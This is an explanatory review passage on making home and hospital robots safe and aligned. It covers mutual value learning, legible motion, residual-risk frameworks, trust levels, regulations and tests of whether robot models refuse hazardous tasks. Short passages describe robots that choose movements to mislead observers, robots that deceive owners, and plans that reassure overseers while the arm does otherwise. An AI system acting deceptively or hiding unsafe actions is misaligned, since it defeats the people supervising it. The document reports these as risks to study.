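Yuan and colleagues varied only the information the scouts gave the player. One group saw only the proposed routes. Another also read a sentence about each route's main benefit, such as how well it ranked for saving time. The third group read about both the benefits and the drawbacks, for instance that a scout prioritized saving time over exploration. The analysis covers 135 students, 45 in each group.

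The table gives Kendall's rank correlation between the scouts' ranking of the goals and the true ranking. The correlation is 1 when the two rankings match and about 0 when they are unrelated.

| What the player saw | Scouts' grasp of the player's values | Player's grasp of the scouts' values | Average playing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routes only | 0.2 | Did not improve | 20.8 minutes |
| Routes and benefits | 0.4 | Improved | 22.5 minutes |
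| Routes, benefits and costs | 0.5 | Improved, and was the most accurate | 32.3 minutes |

Ignoring ties, a correlation of 0.5 means the scouts put about three-quarters of goal pairs in the right order, compared with half by guessing. The scouts used the same learning method in every group, so the improvement probably came from the players, who gave more useful answers when they understood the proposals.

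Information about costs did not significantly improve what the scouts learned, but it gave players a more accurate picture of the scouts. It also took about ten extra minutes. The same trade-off would apply to a home robot. If the robot says only that the direct route saves twenty seconds, the adult may know enough to teach it, but won't have been told that the route passes over the child.

Yuan and colleagues excluded 13 people whose alignment scores were outliers, so the results describe fairly typical players. They did not test whether better alignment improved the scouts' performance. Trust in the scouts did not differ between the groups, perhaps because the scouts always reached their destination. As in the Minecraft study, the players knew exactly what they were supposed to want, so nobody had to work out their own values or change their mind, as a family might after a near miss with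 the tea.

### Safe, understandable and correctly understood

Reading explanations takes time, and few people want to do it while a robot is handing them a hot cup. In *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction*, Pagliarani, Stölzle and colleagues (2026) want the robot to explain itself mainly through its movements, using words, lights and sounds to clear up whatever remains ambiguous.

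They argue that a claim of trustworthiness needs evidence on three dimensions. Safety means that physical risk stays within bounds suited to the task and the people involved, and that the robot recovers safely when something goes wrong. Behavioural intelligibility means people can anticipate the robot's actions and infer its goals. Perceptual alignment means people have an accurate idea of the robot's abilities, limits and role.

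Designers can work on each dimension through the robot's body, control system and communication. Here is how that might look for a robot carrying a cup.

| | Body | Control | Communication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Padding softens a bump | The arm slows when someone moves unexpectedly | A light warns that the arm is about to extend |
| Behavioural intelligibility | The arm bends in a way people can learn to expect | The arm moves smoothly towards the recipient's hand | The head turns towards the recipient |
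| Perceptual alignment | The arm looks as soft or stiff as it is | Visible hesitation matches real uncertainty | The robot shows people what it cannot do |

A change that helps in one cell can cause problems in another. A softer arm hits less hard, but it can recoil in ways that are hard to predict, and people may believe it cannot hurt them because it looks gentle.

For safety during contact, Pagliarani and colleagues define a force margin,

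ρ(t) = 1 − F(t)/F_max,

where F(t) is the contact force at time t and F_max is the highest force allowed for this person in this situation. The margin is positive while the force is within the limit, zero at the limit and negative beyond it. Because predictions can be wrong, they also want the robot to calculate a cautious lower bound on the smallest margin an action could produce. The robot should act only if that bound is positive, and otherwise switch to a prepared fallback.

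The force margin covers blunt impacts and sustained pressure but not heat, which needs a separate criterion. A robot could brush against the toddler with a force well below the limit and still spill hot tea down the child's back.

### When a clear movement is an unexpected one

*Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) distinguishes two parts of behavioural intelligibility. A predictable movement is one that an observer who knows the robot's goal would expect. A legible movement lets an observer who does not know the goal work it out quickly. *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2014) compares the distinction to handwriting. People write more clearly when someone else has to read the result, but a friend who opened their diary would expect the usual scrawl.

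Pagliarani and colleagues measure the two as

predictability = (1/N) · log p(ξ | g, s)

legibility = ∫ w(t) · p(g | ξ₀…ₜ, s) dt / ∫ w(t) dt.

Here ξ is the robot's path divided into N steps, g is its actual goal, s is the situation, and p is a model of what people expect. The term ξ₀…ₜ is the part of the path the observer has seen by time t. The weight w(t) decreases over time, so the robot scores higher if people recognise its goal early.

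When a robot has only one plausible goal, the movement people expect also makes that goal clear. With several plausible goals, the expected movement can leave the goal unclear. Suppose the robot is reaching to put the cup in the grandparent's hand, and a low table stands 40 cm to the left of that hand. Both are about a metre away. Anyone who knew the goal would expect a straight reach, but for the first half metre it looks much like a reach for the table. Swinging the arm out to the right would make the goal clearer, but people would be less likely to expect that movement.

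A simplified version of Dragan and Srinivasa's model quantifies this. Suppose the observer initially thinks the two goals are equally likely, and considers a path about 2.7 times less likely for every 10 cm of unnecessary length.

| Path to the grandparent's hand | Extra length | Observer's confidence in the right goal, halfway | How expected the path is, relative to the straight one |
|---|---|---|---|
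| Straight | 0 cm | 68% | 1 |
| Bent outwards by 20 cm | 7 cm | 88% | 0.48 |
| Bent outwards by 50 cm | 40 cm | 95% | 0.02 |

The small bend is probably worthwhile, but the large one gains little, and real observers may react to it worse than the model predicts. In studies with novice users, Dragan and Srinivasa found that some exaggeration helped convey intent, but too much confused people and lowered their confidence. Their planner therefore searches for the most legible path within a limit on how unexpected it may be.

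Legible movement can also replace some of the explanations that Yuan's scouts gave in words. In *Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026), a person steers a robot while the robot infers the goal and helps. If the robot moves in a way that reveals its guess, the person can let it take over as soon as they see that the guess is right. This reduced users' effort by 27 per cent in a physical study and 47 per cent in simulation.

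Designers also have to decide what the robot's movement should reveal. *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion* (2026), a study of people and robots meeting in hallways, hypothesizes that showing which side the robot will pass on helps people more than showing its destination.

### Finding out what people expect

Both measures depend on p, the model of people's expectations, which somebody has to estimate. Pagliarani and colleagues propose using demonstrations and corrections, the same evidence that reward learning uses. They first fit a model to the movements that people demonstrate, then adjust it according to how often people let a movement continue:

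p(ξ) ∝ p_demo(ξ) · P(no intervention | ξ).

Suppose the demonstrations suggest a probability of 0.6 for the direct route and 0.4 for the detour. People interrupt the direct route half the time and the detour one time in ten. Multiplying each route's probability by the chance that it isn't interrupted gives 0.30 for the direct route and 0.36 for the detour. After rescaling so that the two sum to 1, the detour becomes the more expected route, with a probability of about 0.55.

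The adjustment doesn't distinguish surprise from disapproval. An adult may grab the arm on the direct route because they expected the movement and thought it dangerous. An adult who is out of the room never intervenes, so every movement would look expected. Pagliarani and colleagues describe their estimates as proxies and want researchers to check them against how surprised people say they are and how well they can anticipate what the robot will do.

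### Handing a cup to a hospital patient

Pagliarani and colleagues illustrate the framework with a humanoid that uses soft arms to hand a cup of water to an elderly hospital patient. They give no figures, so the numbers below are illustrative, not medical limits.

If the limit for this patient is 50 newtons (N) and the measured peak force is 35 N, the margin is 1 − 35/50 = 0.3. For a frailer patient with a limit of 30 N, the same movement has a margin of about −0.17 and is unsafe. The spread of results matters too. If one trial in twenty exceeds 52 N, the cautious bound for the first patient, at a tolerated risk of 5 per cent, is 1 − 52/50 = −0.04. The robot should then use a gentler movement or its fallback, even though the typical trial looks safe.

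Even if every trial stayed at 35 N, the patient might not know when to take the cup, because the arm could be about to hand it over or set it down on the bedside table. Suppose the patient's confidence in a handover is 0.5, 0.5 and 0.9 in three successive seconds, with weights of 3, 2 and 1. Legibility is then (1.5 + 1.0 + 0.9)/6 ≈ 0.57. If the arm heads for the patient's hand from the start, and confidence is 0.7, 0.9 and 0.95, legibility rises to about 0.81. The force margin could be 0.3 in both cases. The patient also needs to know when the gripper will let go, which a score for recognising the goal does not measure.

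To check perceptual alignment, a researcher would ask the patient how hard the arm could press. A patient who guesses 10 N because the arm looks soft has underestimated the force by 25 N and may be unprepared for the contact. Pagliarani and colleagues want designers to report all these results separately, so that readers can see when a patient misunderstands the arm even though its force margin is good.

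Their paper reports no experiments. It draws on earlier evidence for some parts of the approach, including industrial force limits and the studies of legible motion. The claim that all three dimensions are necessary is a proposal, as are the method for estimating expectations from corrections, the combined set of measures and the handover procedure. Two practical suggestions are also untested. One is a structured first session in which people experience the robot's limits before using it unsupervised. The other is a shared set of signals for what robots can and cannot do, standardised like traffic signals so that people would not have to learn new ones for each robot.

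### What mutual learning needs from people

In Yuan's game, people and scouts needed about 16 rounds of communication to get a partial ranking of four fixed goals. The scouts' estimates settled within the first quarter of the game. Players took half the game to understand the scouts when given full explanations, and three-quarters when given brief ones. A family that lives with a robot for years has time for this, but a carer who covers one afternoon or a patient on the first day in hospital does not. What people learn can also go out of date, since a software update may change the robot while the family still expects its old behaviour.

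The approach also relies on people wanting to teach. Yuan's scouts interpret every answer as an attempt to help them, so a teenager who enjoys watching the robot race would teach it that speed matters. Li, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Belief-Driven Value Alignment for Human-Robot Collaboration*, studied human partners who are merely unreliable. They extended cooperative inverse reinforcement learning so that the human keeps an estimate of what the robot believes and can choose more instructive actions. In one test, a simulated human picks ingredients, and the robot has to infer the intended dish.

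When the simulated human acted almost at random, the robot's beliefs never settled. More rational humans worked out the robot's beliefs sooner, after about 80 steps for the most rational and 260 for a moderately rational one. But the robot learned the human's true values less well from the most rational human than from a somewhat less rational one. Li and colleagues infer that highly rational humans are worse at choosing actions that teach the robot. These are simulations, but a similar problem can arise in a home, where an adult may know that the robot puts speed first but be too busy to correct it.

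Bystanders may get no chance to teach the robot. Pagliarani and colleagues include bystanders as well as users in their definition of trustworthiness, and their handover procedure collects demonstrations that reflect both groups' expectations. That could work for the grandparent or a regular visitor, but a toddler cannot demonstrate a safe route or fill in a questionnaire about surprise. Dragan and Srinivasa cite research suggesting that even infants interpret movements as directed at goals, so a toddler might recognise that the arm is heading for the table but would still not know that the tea is hot. Someone else has to represent the child's interests, and if that is the adult in a hurry, mutual learning will lead the robot and the adult to agree at the child's expense.

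A robot can also pursue a bad goal in an understandable way. Pagliarani's two measures, predictability and legibility, take the goal g as given, so a robot that heads straight for the grandparent at full speed, past the toddler, could score well on both. Its force margin would also stay perfect as long as it touched nobody. *Legible Robot Motion Planning* (Dragan, 2015) extends the mathematics of legibility to deception, since a robot that can predict what an observer will infer can also choose movements that mislead.

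If a robot has a bad goal, it is still better for people to be able to see it, because someone who recognises it early has more time to stop the robot. That helps the toddler only if the person is watching and close enough to reach the cup.

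## The fifth approach: bound the harm that remains

Each of the four approaches above lets some deliveries go wrong. The robot that learned from corrections drove past the toddler on Saturday, the constrained policy still made close passes, and legible movement only helps someone who is watching. Combining the approaches could reduce these failures, but it would be unwise to assume none remain.

Researchers taking the fifth approach plan for failures. They ask how bad a failure could get, who would be harmed, who would be held responsible, and whether anyone could change the robot afterwards. A simple example is putting a lid on a cup of tea. If the robot misjudges where the toddler is and tips the cup, less tea reaches the child, even though the lid does nothing to improve the robot's judgement.

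### Why incidents will recur

Van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues (2026), in *Acceptable Misalignment*, make the case for robots that keep learning new skills and goals during use. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Designers cannot foresee everything such a robot will learn, or every place where people will use it.
2. To make its behaviour acceptable in unforeseen situations, they would have to build a robot that reasons morally, or give it a set of values with rules for ranking them.
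3. Building a moral reasoner does not seem realistic at present, and such a robot might not share our values anyway.
4. Any set of values faces four challenges that nobody can fully overcome.
5. Some misalignment incidents will therefore keep happening.
6. Even a closely aligned robot may learn something unacceptable, so maximising alignment is not enough.
7. Developers should therefore work out what would make the remaining incidents acceptable, and aim for that.

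The four challenges in step 4 come from the work of Gabriel and of Zhi-Xuan and colleagues:

- **Who chooses the values.** Not everyone affected can take part. The toddler certainly can't.
- **Which values they choose.** A short list leaves a lot to interpretation, while a long one contains conflicts, such as privacy against safety in the grandparent's room.
- **How values change.** A grandparent who welcomed the robot's reports to the family in spring may resent them by autumn.
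- **How engineers implement them.** Values come with background assumptions and exceptions that engineers may never fully capture in code or training data.

Of these challenges, disagreement gives step 5 the strongest support. If the adult wants a report and the grandparent wants silence, whatever the robot does is misaligned with one of them, and better engineering won't change that. The implementation challenge gives weaker support because it shows only that nobody has encoded values completely, not that doing so is impossible. Van Lier and colleagues call full alignment "theoretically and practically impossible", but a list of unsolved problems can't prove that. A developer about to sell a robot, however, needs only the weaker claim that full alignment is not available now.

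### A mathematical limit on agreement

Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, supports part of this argument with mathematics. He models alignment as a conversation in which N agents, some human and some artificial, exchange messages about M objectives. Each objective f gives every possible state of the world a score between 0 and 1. The conversation succeeds if, for every objective and every pair of agents i and k,

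Pr( |Eᵢ[f] − Eₖ[f]| ≤ ε ) > 1 − δ.

Here Eᵢ[f] is the score that agent i expects after the conversation, ε is how much disagreement the agents can tolerate, and δ is the chance of failure they can tolerate. Suppose one objective is the toddler's safety. If the adult expects a score of 0.95 and the robot expects 0.90, they agree to within ε = 0.1.

Nayebi proves that in some cases, any method of communication needs at least on the order of

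M · N² · log(1/ε)

bits. The expression leaves out a constant, so it describes how the cost grows and does not give an exact count. Twice as many objectives double the minimum, and a hospital ward with 30 agents needs a hundred times as much communication as a household with three.

The assumptions are generous. The agents are perfectly rational, have unlimited computing power and receive every message intact. Each also knows which situations the others can tell apart, though they may start with different beliefs. Nayebi argues that if agreement is hard even under these conditions, it can only be harder for real people and robots. However, the bound describes the worst case. Some combinations of objectives and beliefs make agreement this hard, but a particular family's may be nowhere near them.

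For a household, the minimum is also tiny. With three agents, ten objectives and an ε of 0.01, the expression comes to about 600 bits if the constant is 1, which is about as much data as a short text message. The minimum becomes impractically large when the number of objectives grows with the number of situations. Thirty yes-or-no facts about a room, such as whether the toddler is awake or the cup is full, allow more than a billion combinations, so M would exceed a billion if people wanted a separate objective for each one. Nayebi therefore concludes that encoding all human values is intractable, and that people need to agree on a small set.

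When two agents learn about each other's beliefs by sampling, and their initial beliefs differ by a small amount ν, there are cases in which they need on the order of 1/ν samples before they can start the conversation. Suppose the adult and the robot differ only over what happens when a toddler pulls on the tray, and this accounts for one ten-thousandth of the probability. They may then need about 10,000 samples to discover the difference. Nayebi advises concentrating oversight on the situations that matter most for safety, since covering all situations evenly would take too long. In this example, that would mean having a tester pull on the tray deliberately.

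Nayebi also calculates that agents with limited computing power could need more steps than there are atoms in the universe, even if there are only two of them and one objective. This figure is an upper limit for one procedure, so another procedure might be much faster.

None of this proves that alignment is impossible. Nayebi also gives a procedure by which his ideal agents always reach agreement, and he describes alignment as tractable in principle if people restrict the objectives. His results support van Lier and colleagues' doubts about a complete set of values, but they are more encouraging about a short one. Agreement is a weaker goal than safety, however. The adult and the robot could agree perfectly that speed comes first and still put the toddler, who has no part in the agreement, at risk.

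### Three conditions on the remaining risk

Van Lier and colleagues compare a robot to a playground. Children will sometimes fall no matter how carefully someone designs the playground, so the designer keeps the heights low, softens the ground and removes sharp edges. Although most falls are minor, a parent would still want to know how often children fall, who is most at risk, and whether the designer could reasonably have done more.

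They propose that the risk left after such precautions, the residual risk, is acceptable only when it is limited, justified and open to revision.

A risk is *limited* when there are credible bounds on the harm. The harm's likelihood, severity, duration, and reversibility all matter, as do the number and vulnerability of the people exposed and whether small harms could add up. Someone might tolerate lukewarm tea every week but not a very small chance of a permanent scar.

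Whether a risk is justified depends partly on who bears it. In the tea scene, the adult saves a few minutes and the toddler carries most of the risk of a burn. Van Lier and colleagues stress that people may accept a technology because they lack information or alternatives, so its popularity does not make its risks ethically acceptable. The people exposed also need a way to get protection or redress.

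Finally, the assessment has to stay *open to revision*, because conditions change. Because summers are hotter, playground equipment now burns children in places where it used to be safe. In the tea household, the toddler learns to climb and may reach tea that used to be out of reach.

### Should developers stop maximising alignment?

Even if full alignment is impossible, that alone is not an argument against maximising alignment. Surgeons cannot eliminate all errors, but they still try to make as few as possible.

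Van Lier and colleagues have a better reason, which is that closer alignment does not always mean more acceptable behaviour. Suppose that in 1,000 deliveries, robot A goes against the family's wishes once, by scalding someone, and robot B does so 50 times, always by bringing lukewarm tea. Robot A is better aligned if we count incidents, but any parent would choose B.

Someone who favours maximising alignment can reply that counting incidents is a poor way to measure it. If a scald counts as 1,000 units of harm and a lukewarm cup as 1, robot A causes 1,000 units per thousand deliveries and robot B causes 50, so a maximiser who accounts for severity would also choose B.

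Even given that reply, maximising identifies only the best robot available, which may not be good enough to use. Similarly, constrained training could choose the slow carry when even that broke the family's limit. A total score also doesn't show who bears the harm.

In practice, the disagreement is smaller than it looks. Van Lier and colleagues want developers to align the robot "as far as reasonably possible" at each stage, which is close to maximising. They add a second decision about whether the remaining risk is acceptable, with the option of not deploying the robot.

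A more serious objection is that deciding which harms are acceptable already requires values. This brings back three of the four challenges, because someone has to choose who decides, those people have to choose what counts as harm, and their views may change.

The fourth is easier to deal with because people can judge a robot without first translating their judgement into code. The decision is also narrower. A panel considering hot drinks in homes with small children has to compare a few specific harms, and people who disagree deeply about privacy may still agree about scalds. This fits Nayebi's advice to keep the list of objectives short. But the approach helps much less when people dispute the harm. If the panel allows the robot to report on the grandparent, the grandparent can object just as they could object to a line in a robot constitution.

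### Four stages from the workshop to the home

Van Lier and colleagues want people to do much of the work of avoiding harm, as they already do with animals. Dog owners don't expect their dog to share their values, but they know what it can physically do and how it has behaved before, so they close the gate when a toddler visits. A robot could be similarly safe to live with if people could anticipate how it might go wrong. One weakness of the comparison is that a software update can change a robot overnight, while a dog stays much the same.

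The framework has four stages for introducing robots. In *system alignment*, developers make the robot robust and, where possible, able to work despite faults. They test it and disclose what they don't know. They also match its appearance to its abilities. If a robot has eyes that cannot see, a parent could assume it has noticed their child. Boston Dynamics' Atlas humanoid has a different mismatch. Its joints let it stand up in ways no person can, so its human shape is a poor guide to how it will move.

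In *context alignment*, a group of experts decides where the robot may work and in what role. For a tea robot, the group might include a burns nurse, a professional carer and a lawyer. They list possible incidents, judge how likely and severe each is, and decide whether the risk is acceptable, unacceptable, or acceptable after further changes. One such change is to adapt the surroundings, for instance by allowing hot drinks only where there is a high shelf. Van Lier and colleagues advise against adapting the surroundings if a person would do the job better, because the changes would burden workers and residents.

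*Normative alignment* happens inside an organisation such as a hospital, school or museum, where it is easier to identify everyone affected and several people can supervise. As the robot learns how to be useful there, staff gradually widen the area it works in and phase out harmful or inconvenient behaviour. The result is an "authorized envelope", a set of boundaries on what the robot may learn from then on.

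The robot enters private homes only after this, for *individual alignment*, in which it adapts to a household within the envelope. Van Lier and colleagues suggest licences for specialised robots, insurance against malfunctions, a team that can remove a faulty robot from a home, and penalties for people who misuse robots.

If the tea robot spends its normative stage on a ward for older patients, it might arrive at the house with an envelope that is well tested for serving tea to grandparents but doesn't cover toddlers. The experts in the context stage would have to notice this gap in advance or require a second trial somewhere with small children. The framework is also still a proposal, and Van Lier and colleagues leave open who would oversee the stages and which laws would make companies follow them.

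### Keeping a claim of safety true

To claim that a robot's risk is limited, people need to know what the robot can do and under what conditions. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence*, a survey published in July 2026, proposes a framework for making such claims. The framework's goal is "sustained safe success", which means reliably completing the intended tasks while keeping risk within acceptable bounds. It divides this work into four layers.

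| Layer | Responsibility | In the tea scene |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Propose useful actions and estimate how uncertain they are | Suggests a route and flags that the toddler is out of view |
| System | Carry out permitted actions dependably and contain faults | Limits the arm's speed, and lowers the cup to the counter if a sensor fails |
| Evidence | Establish which claims the tests support | Supports a claim about this arm, this type of cup and this type of room |
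| Deployment | Keep the claim valid during use | Blocks the task after someone fits an untested gripper |

No layer is enough by itself, because errors can pass from one to the next. The other approaches in this reference mostly lack the deployment layer. Before each task, this layer checks whether the robot's condition, surroundings, permissions and fallback options match those the evidence covers. It can then allow, restrict or refuse the task, or refer it to a person. The same delivery might go ahead at normal speed in an empty room, more slowly near the grandparent, and not at all when a camera is faulty.

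These checks continue while the robot is moving, and each needs a deadline. If the toddler is 60 cm from the cup and crawling towards it at 0.3 metres per second, the robot has two seconds to act. A remote operator who needs five seconds to understand the scene can't help, so the robot needs an automatic response that works without a network connection. According to the survey, emergency buttons similarly offer little protection when the person in charge lacks the information, access or time to use them.

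The survey also proposes six levels, T0 to T5, for rating how strong a claim of trustworthiness is. The third column gives an example for a tea robot.

| Level | What it claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| T0: none | Nothing that evidence supports | A promotional video of a perfect delivery |
| T1: constrained | Safe performance of narrow, mostly predefined behaviour, with independent physical limits and constant supervision | Moving a cup along a fixed path behind a barrier |
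| T2: partial | Some bounded skills work under monitoring, with a person ready to step in | Carrying the cup while the adult walks beside it |
| T3: conditional | The robot handles a complete task under validated conditions, and notices in time when it needs help | Making the whole delivery in a tested type of room, and calling the adult early if something changes |
| T4: high | It handles several tasks and a defined set of foreseeable failures without immediate human help | Putting the cup out of reach by itself when a camera fails |
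| T5: sustained | A managed process keeps the claim valid as software, equipment and users change | Losing permission to carry hot drinks after an update until new tests support it |

A level applies to a particular combination of robot, task, place and supervision. The same robot could be at T4 for folding towels and T1 for handling hot tea. If the adult is in the next room and the robot has two seconds to act, T3 is not enough, because it may still depend on a person arriving in time.

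Assessors would look at five dimensions: capability, safety, system assurance, evidence and deployment governance. A robot's overall level cannot be higher than its level on the weakest safety-critical dimension. A robot with excellent hardware and thorough tests would therefore stay at a low level if nobody controlled its software updates. This rule prevents a developer from offsetting weak safeguards with the robot's impressive skills, which an average score would allow.

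The survey leaves the required success rates and the acceptable residual risk to each field's standards. The levels are not a certification scheme and include no numerical thresholds, so a family that saw "T3" on the box would not know how many scalds per million deliveries the label allowed. The survey counts breaches of procedure and authority as failures, alongside collisions, but it has no method for deciding whether the adult or the grandparent has authority over the grandparent's room.

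### Several chances to catch an error

Alexander Robey, George Pappas and colleagues made a shorter proposal in *Science Robotics* in 2026. According to Penn Engineering's *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer* (2026), they recommend three complementary defences: explicit rules for the robot's model, such as a robot constitution; safety checks at several stages of the system; and information about safety in the training data.

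They start from the point, also made by Sinha and colleagues, that an ordinary request can become dangerous because of what is in the room. Robey adds that older robots could often shut down at a predefined limit, because engineers could anticipate most of the risks. Sermanet and colleagues, who proposed the separate "safety brain", agree that written rules are not enough on their own.

The case for several checks is easy to quantify. Suppose each of three checks misses one danger in ten, and their errors are independent. All three then miss the same danger only once in a thousand times. But suppose they all use one camera, and in 5 per cent of dangerous situations the toddler is behind the sofa where the camera can't see. The combined miss rate is now

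0.05 + 0.95 × 0.001 ≈ 0.051,

or about fifty times higher. Adding a fourth check that used the same camera would make almost no difference, while a pressure sensor in the tray might make a large one. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* gives the same warning about backup components that share power, software or calibration.

Each line of defence also covers a different kind of mistake. Safety training makes dangerous movements rarer without ruling them out, and a written rule can apply to a visitor who never appeared in the training data. Neither helps if the gripper slips, which the hardware and its controller must handle.

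### What laws and standards require

Institutions have started to set requirements, but as of December 2026 few of them cover the choices a home robot would have to make.

Once the duties for high-risk systems in the European Union's AI Act apply, Article 9(5) will require providers to ensure that the residual risk from each hazard, and the system's overall residual risk, is acceptable. This covers intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse, which surely includes an adult telling a robot to hurry past a toddler. The Act's risk management extends to fundamental rights as well as health and safety, so it can cover a loss of privacy as well as a burn. But van Lier and colleagues point out that the Act does not fully determine how to decide what is acceptable. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology deliberately leaves the same question open in its voluntary AI Risk Management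 Framework, under which organisations compare residual risk with a tolerance that they, their communities or their regulators have set.

Standards from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) are more specific about physical hazards. ISO already has separate safety standards for industrial and service robots, including ISO 13482 for service robots. A committee is now writing ISO 25785-1 for industrial mobile robots that must keep balancing to stay upright, including humanoids and four-legged robots. ZDNet Korea (2026) reports that the main concern is falling, since these robots can topple if they lose power or their controller fails. More than 120 experts from 17 countries are taking part and aim to publish the standard around May 2028.

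The new standard could reduce the risk of a humanoid falling on someone in a warehouse. Because it covers industrial robots, it would not directly apply to the tea household, and the reported plan does not address whose wishes the robot should follow. ISO standards are voluntary, but Carole Franklin, who directs standards development at the US trade association A3, notes that companies have little choice once customers or regulators ask for certification.

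China has gone further on values. On 30 November 2026, its science ministry released ethical guidelines for research and development on intelligent robots. According to the Chinese newspaper Global Times, their five principles cover human well-being, safety and human oversight, privacy, fairness, and accountability. People must always be able to stop the robot, and developers of highly autonomous robots must define when a person has to confirm an action. Developers may not give robots the goal of getting people to use them longer or become more emotionally attached to them.

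Two days later, the industry ministry said it would seek comments on a proposal to develop a mandatory ethics standard for humanoids. According to Global Times (2026), the standard would bar robots from encouraging emotional dependence, require informed consent for the use of personal data, and make robots identify themselves as robots whenever they are switched on. It would also define the responsibilities of everyone from developers to recyclers. The ministry is still consulting on whether to write the standard.

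| Instrument | Status in December 2026 | Values | Physical hazards |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 9(5) | Law, for high-risk systems | Includes risks to rights, but does not settle what is acceptable | Yes |
| ISO 25785-1 | In development | No | Yes, mainly falls |
| China's research guidelines | Published | Yes | In general terms, through safety and human control |
| China's humanoid ethics standard | Proposed | Yes | Not the main subject |

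In the tea scene, the Chinese guidelines' rule that people can always stop the robot protects the toddler only if stopping includes putting the cup somewhere safe. The guidelines also require developers to carry out targeted risk assessments for robots intended for vulnerable groups, such as minors and older people. The grandparent would probably count if the family bought the robot for elder care, but a developer might read the requirement as not covering the toddler, who is a bystander. If the adult wants to check on the grandparent through the robot's camera, human oversight may favour the adult while privacy favours the grandparent. In Global Times' account, the guidelines' five principles have no order of priority.

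## Whether good judgement reaches the robot's movements

The approaches described so far place values in different parts of the robot. A robot constitution works on the planner, which reasons in words about the toddler's safety before the robot moves. SafeVLA and ShieldVLA train the policy to move safely, whether or not any part of the robot can explain why. A sensible plan does not protect the toddler if the arm does not follow it, and a policy trained only to avoid collisions will not have learned to carry hot tea differently from cold. A unified framework would have to connect the planner and the policy, and recent experiments suggest that the planner's good judgement often does not reach the robot's movements.

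### Three forms of misalignment

Sinha and colleagues sort the risks of general-purpose robots into three groups. *Contextual hazards* depend on the situation and the robot's physical state, and cover issues of physical and semantic safety. *Misalignment* means the robot violates the values of the people concerned, or of society, although the user meant no harm. *Adversarial actors* are people who misuse the robot or attack its software, sensors or communications. The groups overlap. For example, a scald is a contextual hazard, but it is also misalignment if the robot reached over the toddler because it put speed first.

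The misalignment group includes robots that merely seem unsafe, make offensive gestures, or deceive their owners, for instance by sweeping rubbish under the rug. Sinha and colleagues also distinguish three forms of misalignment by where the fault lies.

In *reasoning misalignment*, the plan is wrong before the robot moves. The tea robot might plan to carry the cup straight across the play mat because the adult is in a hurry.

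*Action misalignment* occurs when a robot carries out an acceptable plan with an unacceptable movement. A robot that plans to pick up a bag of crisps may grip it hard enough to crush the crisps. The tea robot may plan to hand the cup to the grandparent, then thrust it forward so abruptly that tea spills over their fingers.

In *reasoning-action misalignment*, a robot's movement does not match its plan. For example, the planner writes "keep away from the child", but the arm swings a cup over the child's head. A robot can also do the right thing for the wrong reason. If it has only learned to avoid the bright colours of a play mat, it will go around a toddler on the mat but will stop doing so when the mat is removed. Sinha and colleagues warn that a mismatch between plan and movement complicates oversight. An adult who reads the plan on a screen will feel reassured when they should step in.

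### How sound parts make an unsound whole

Verbal instructions usually leave out geometry and force. "Keep away from the child" gives no distance, height or speed, so the controller has to supply them. If it learned the phrase from demonstrations with empty cups, it may stay only 20 centimetres away, which is too close for hot tea. A plan can also go out of date, for instance if the child crawls into a route that was clear when the planner chose it.

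Each part also relies on assumptions about the other. The planner may choose a narrow gap that is safe only if the controller slows down near people, but the controller may keep its speed because its training routes never went near people. Sinha and colleagues warn that mismatches in representation or timing between layers can cause unsafe behaviour that neither layer would produce alone. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* adds that an early error can stay hidden until much later. If the planner mistakes the low table for the high shelf at the start, every movement can be smooth and careful until the robot puts the tea down within the toddler's reach.

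High scores for the separate parts can therefore be misleading. Suppose the planner is right in 95 per cent of deliveries and the controller in 90 per cent. If they never make an error on the same delivery, 5 + 10 = 15 per cent of deliveries contain an error, and both are right in 85 per cent. If the planner errs only when the controller does too, both are right in 90 per cent. If their errors are independent, the figure is 0.95 × 0.90 = 85.5 per cent. In general, for accuracies p and q,

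max(0, p + q − 1) ≤ P(both right) ≤ min(p, q).

Even this range depends on the controller still achieving 90 per cent with instructions from this planner. If testers measured the 90 per cent using tidy instructions written by people, the combined figure could fall below 85 per cent.

### Whether VLAs keep the judgement they start with

Language models can often recognise a dangerous instruction, as their ASIMOV scores suggest. Developers build VLAs from such models, and *HazardArena* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether VLAs act on the same judgement. It uses pairs of tasks that require similar movements but differ in meaning, such as handing a baby a toy and handing a baby a knife. If a robot fails to hand over the knife, its performance with the toy helps show whether it refused or was just clumsy.

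Chen and colleagues fine-tuned four VLAs on 1,000 demonstrations of ten safe tasks and no unsafe instructions. As the models improved at the safe tasks, they also improved at the unsafe counterparts. By the end, one model, π0, completed 36 per cent of the safe tasks and 33 per cent of the unsafe ones in simulation. In 61 per cent of the unsafe runs, it reached a point just short of irreversible harm. Completion rates and near-harm rates can rank models differently. When told to insert an object into a power outlet, NORA succeeded slightly less often than VLA-Adapter (34 and 36 per cent) but came close to the hazard more often (62 and 46 per cent).

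They repeated the test on a real robot arm, with a soft mannequin as the baby and harmless stand-ins for the hazards. They also trained a second version of π0 on refusals, in which the arm starts the task, approaches the objects and returns to its resting position. The table gives the percentage of trials each version completed, out of 100 per instruction.

| Task | Safe training only: safe twin | Safe training only: unsafe twin | With refusals: safe twin | With refusals: unsafe twin |
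|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand something to a baby | 89 | 82 | 83 | 0 |
| Insert something into an outlet | 33 | 25 | 33 | 1 |
| Discard a cigarette | 37 | 33 | 55 | 0 |
| Mix cleaning products | 29 | 17 | 31 | 1 |
| Discard valuables | 42 | 41 | 35 | 0 |
| Average | 46.0 | 39.6 | 47.4 | 0.4 |

Refusal training worked very well here, and on average it did not reduce the useful work the robot did. But the refusal examples followed the same scenario designs as the tests, so the robot might not refuse an unfamiliar hazard. In simulation, the remaining failures clustered in twin scenarios that looked and sounded alike, which suggests that the models had partly learned surface cues. The tea scene would be harder still, since the adult says the same words whether the toddler is on the floor or asleep upstairs. Also, the right response there is to bring the tea by a safer route, an option that a choice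 between obeying and refusing doesn't include.

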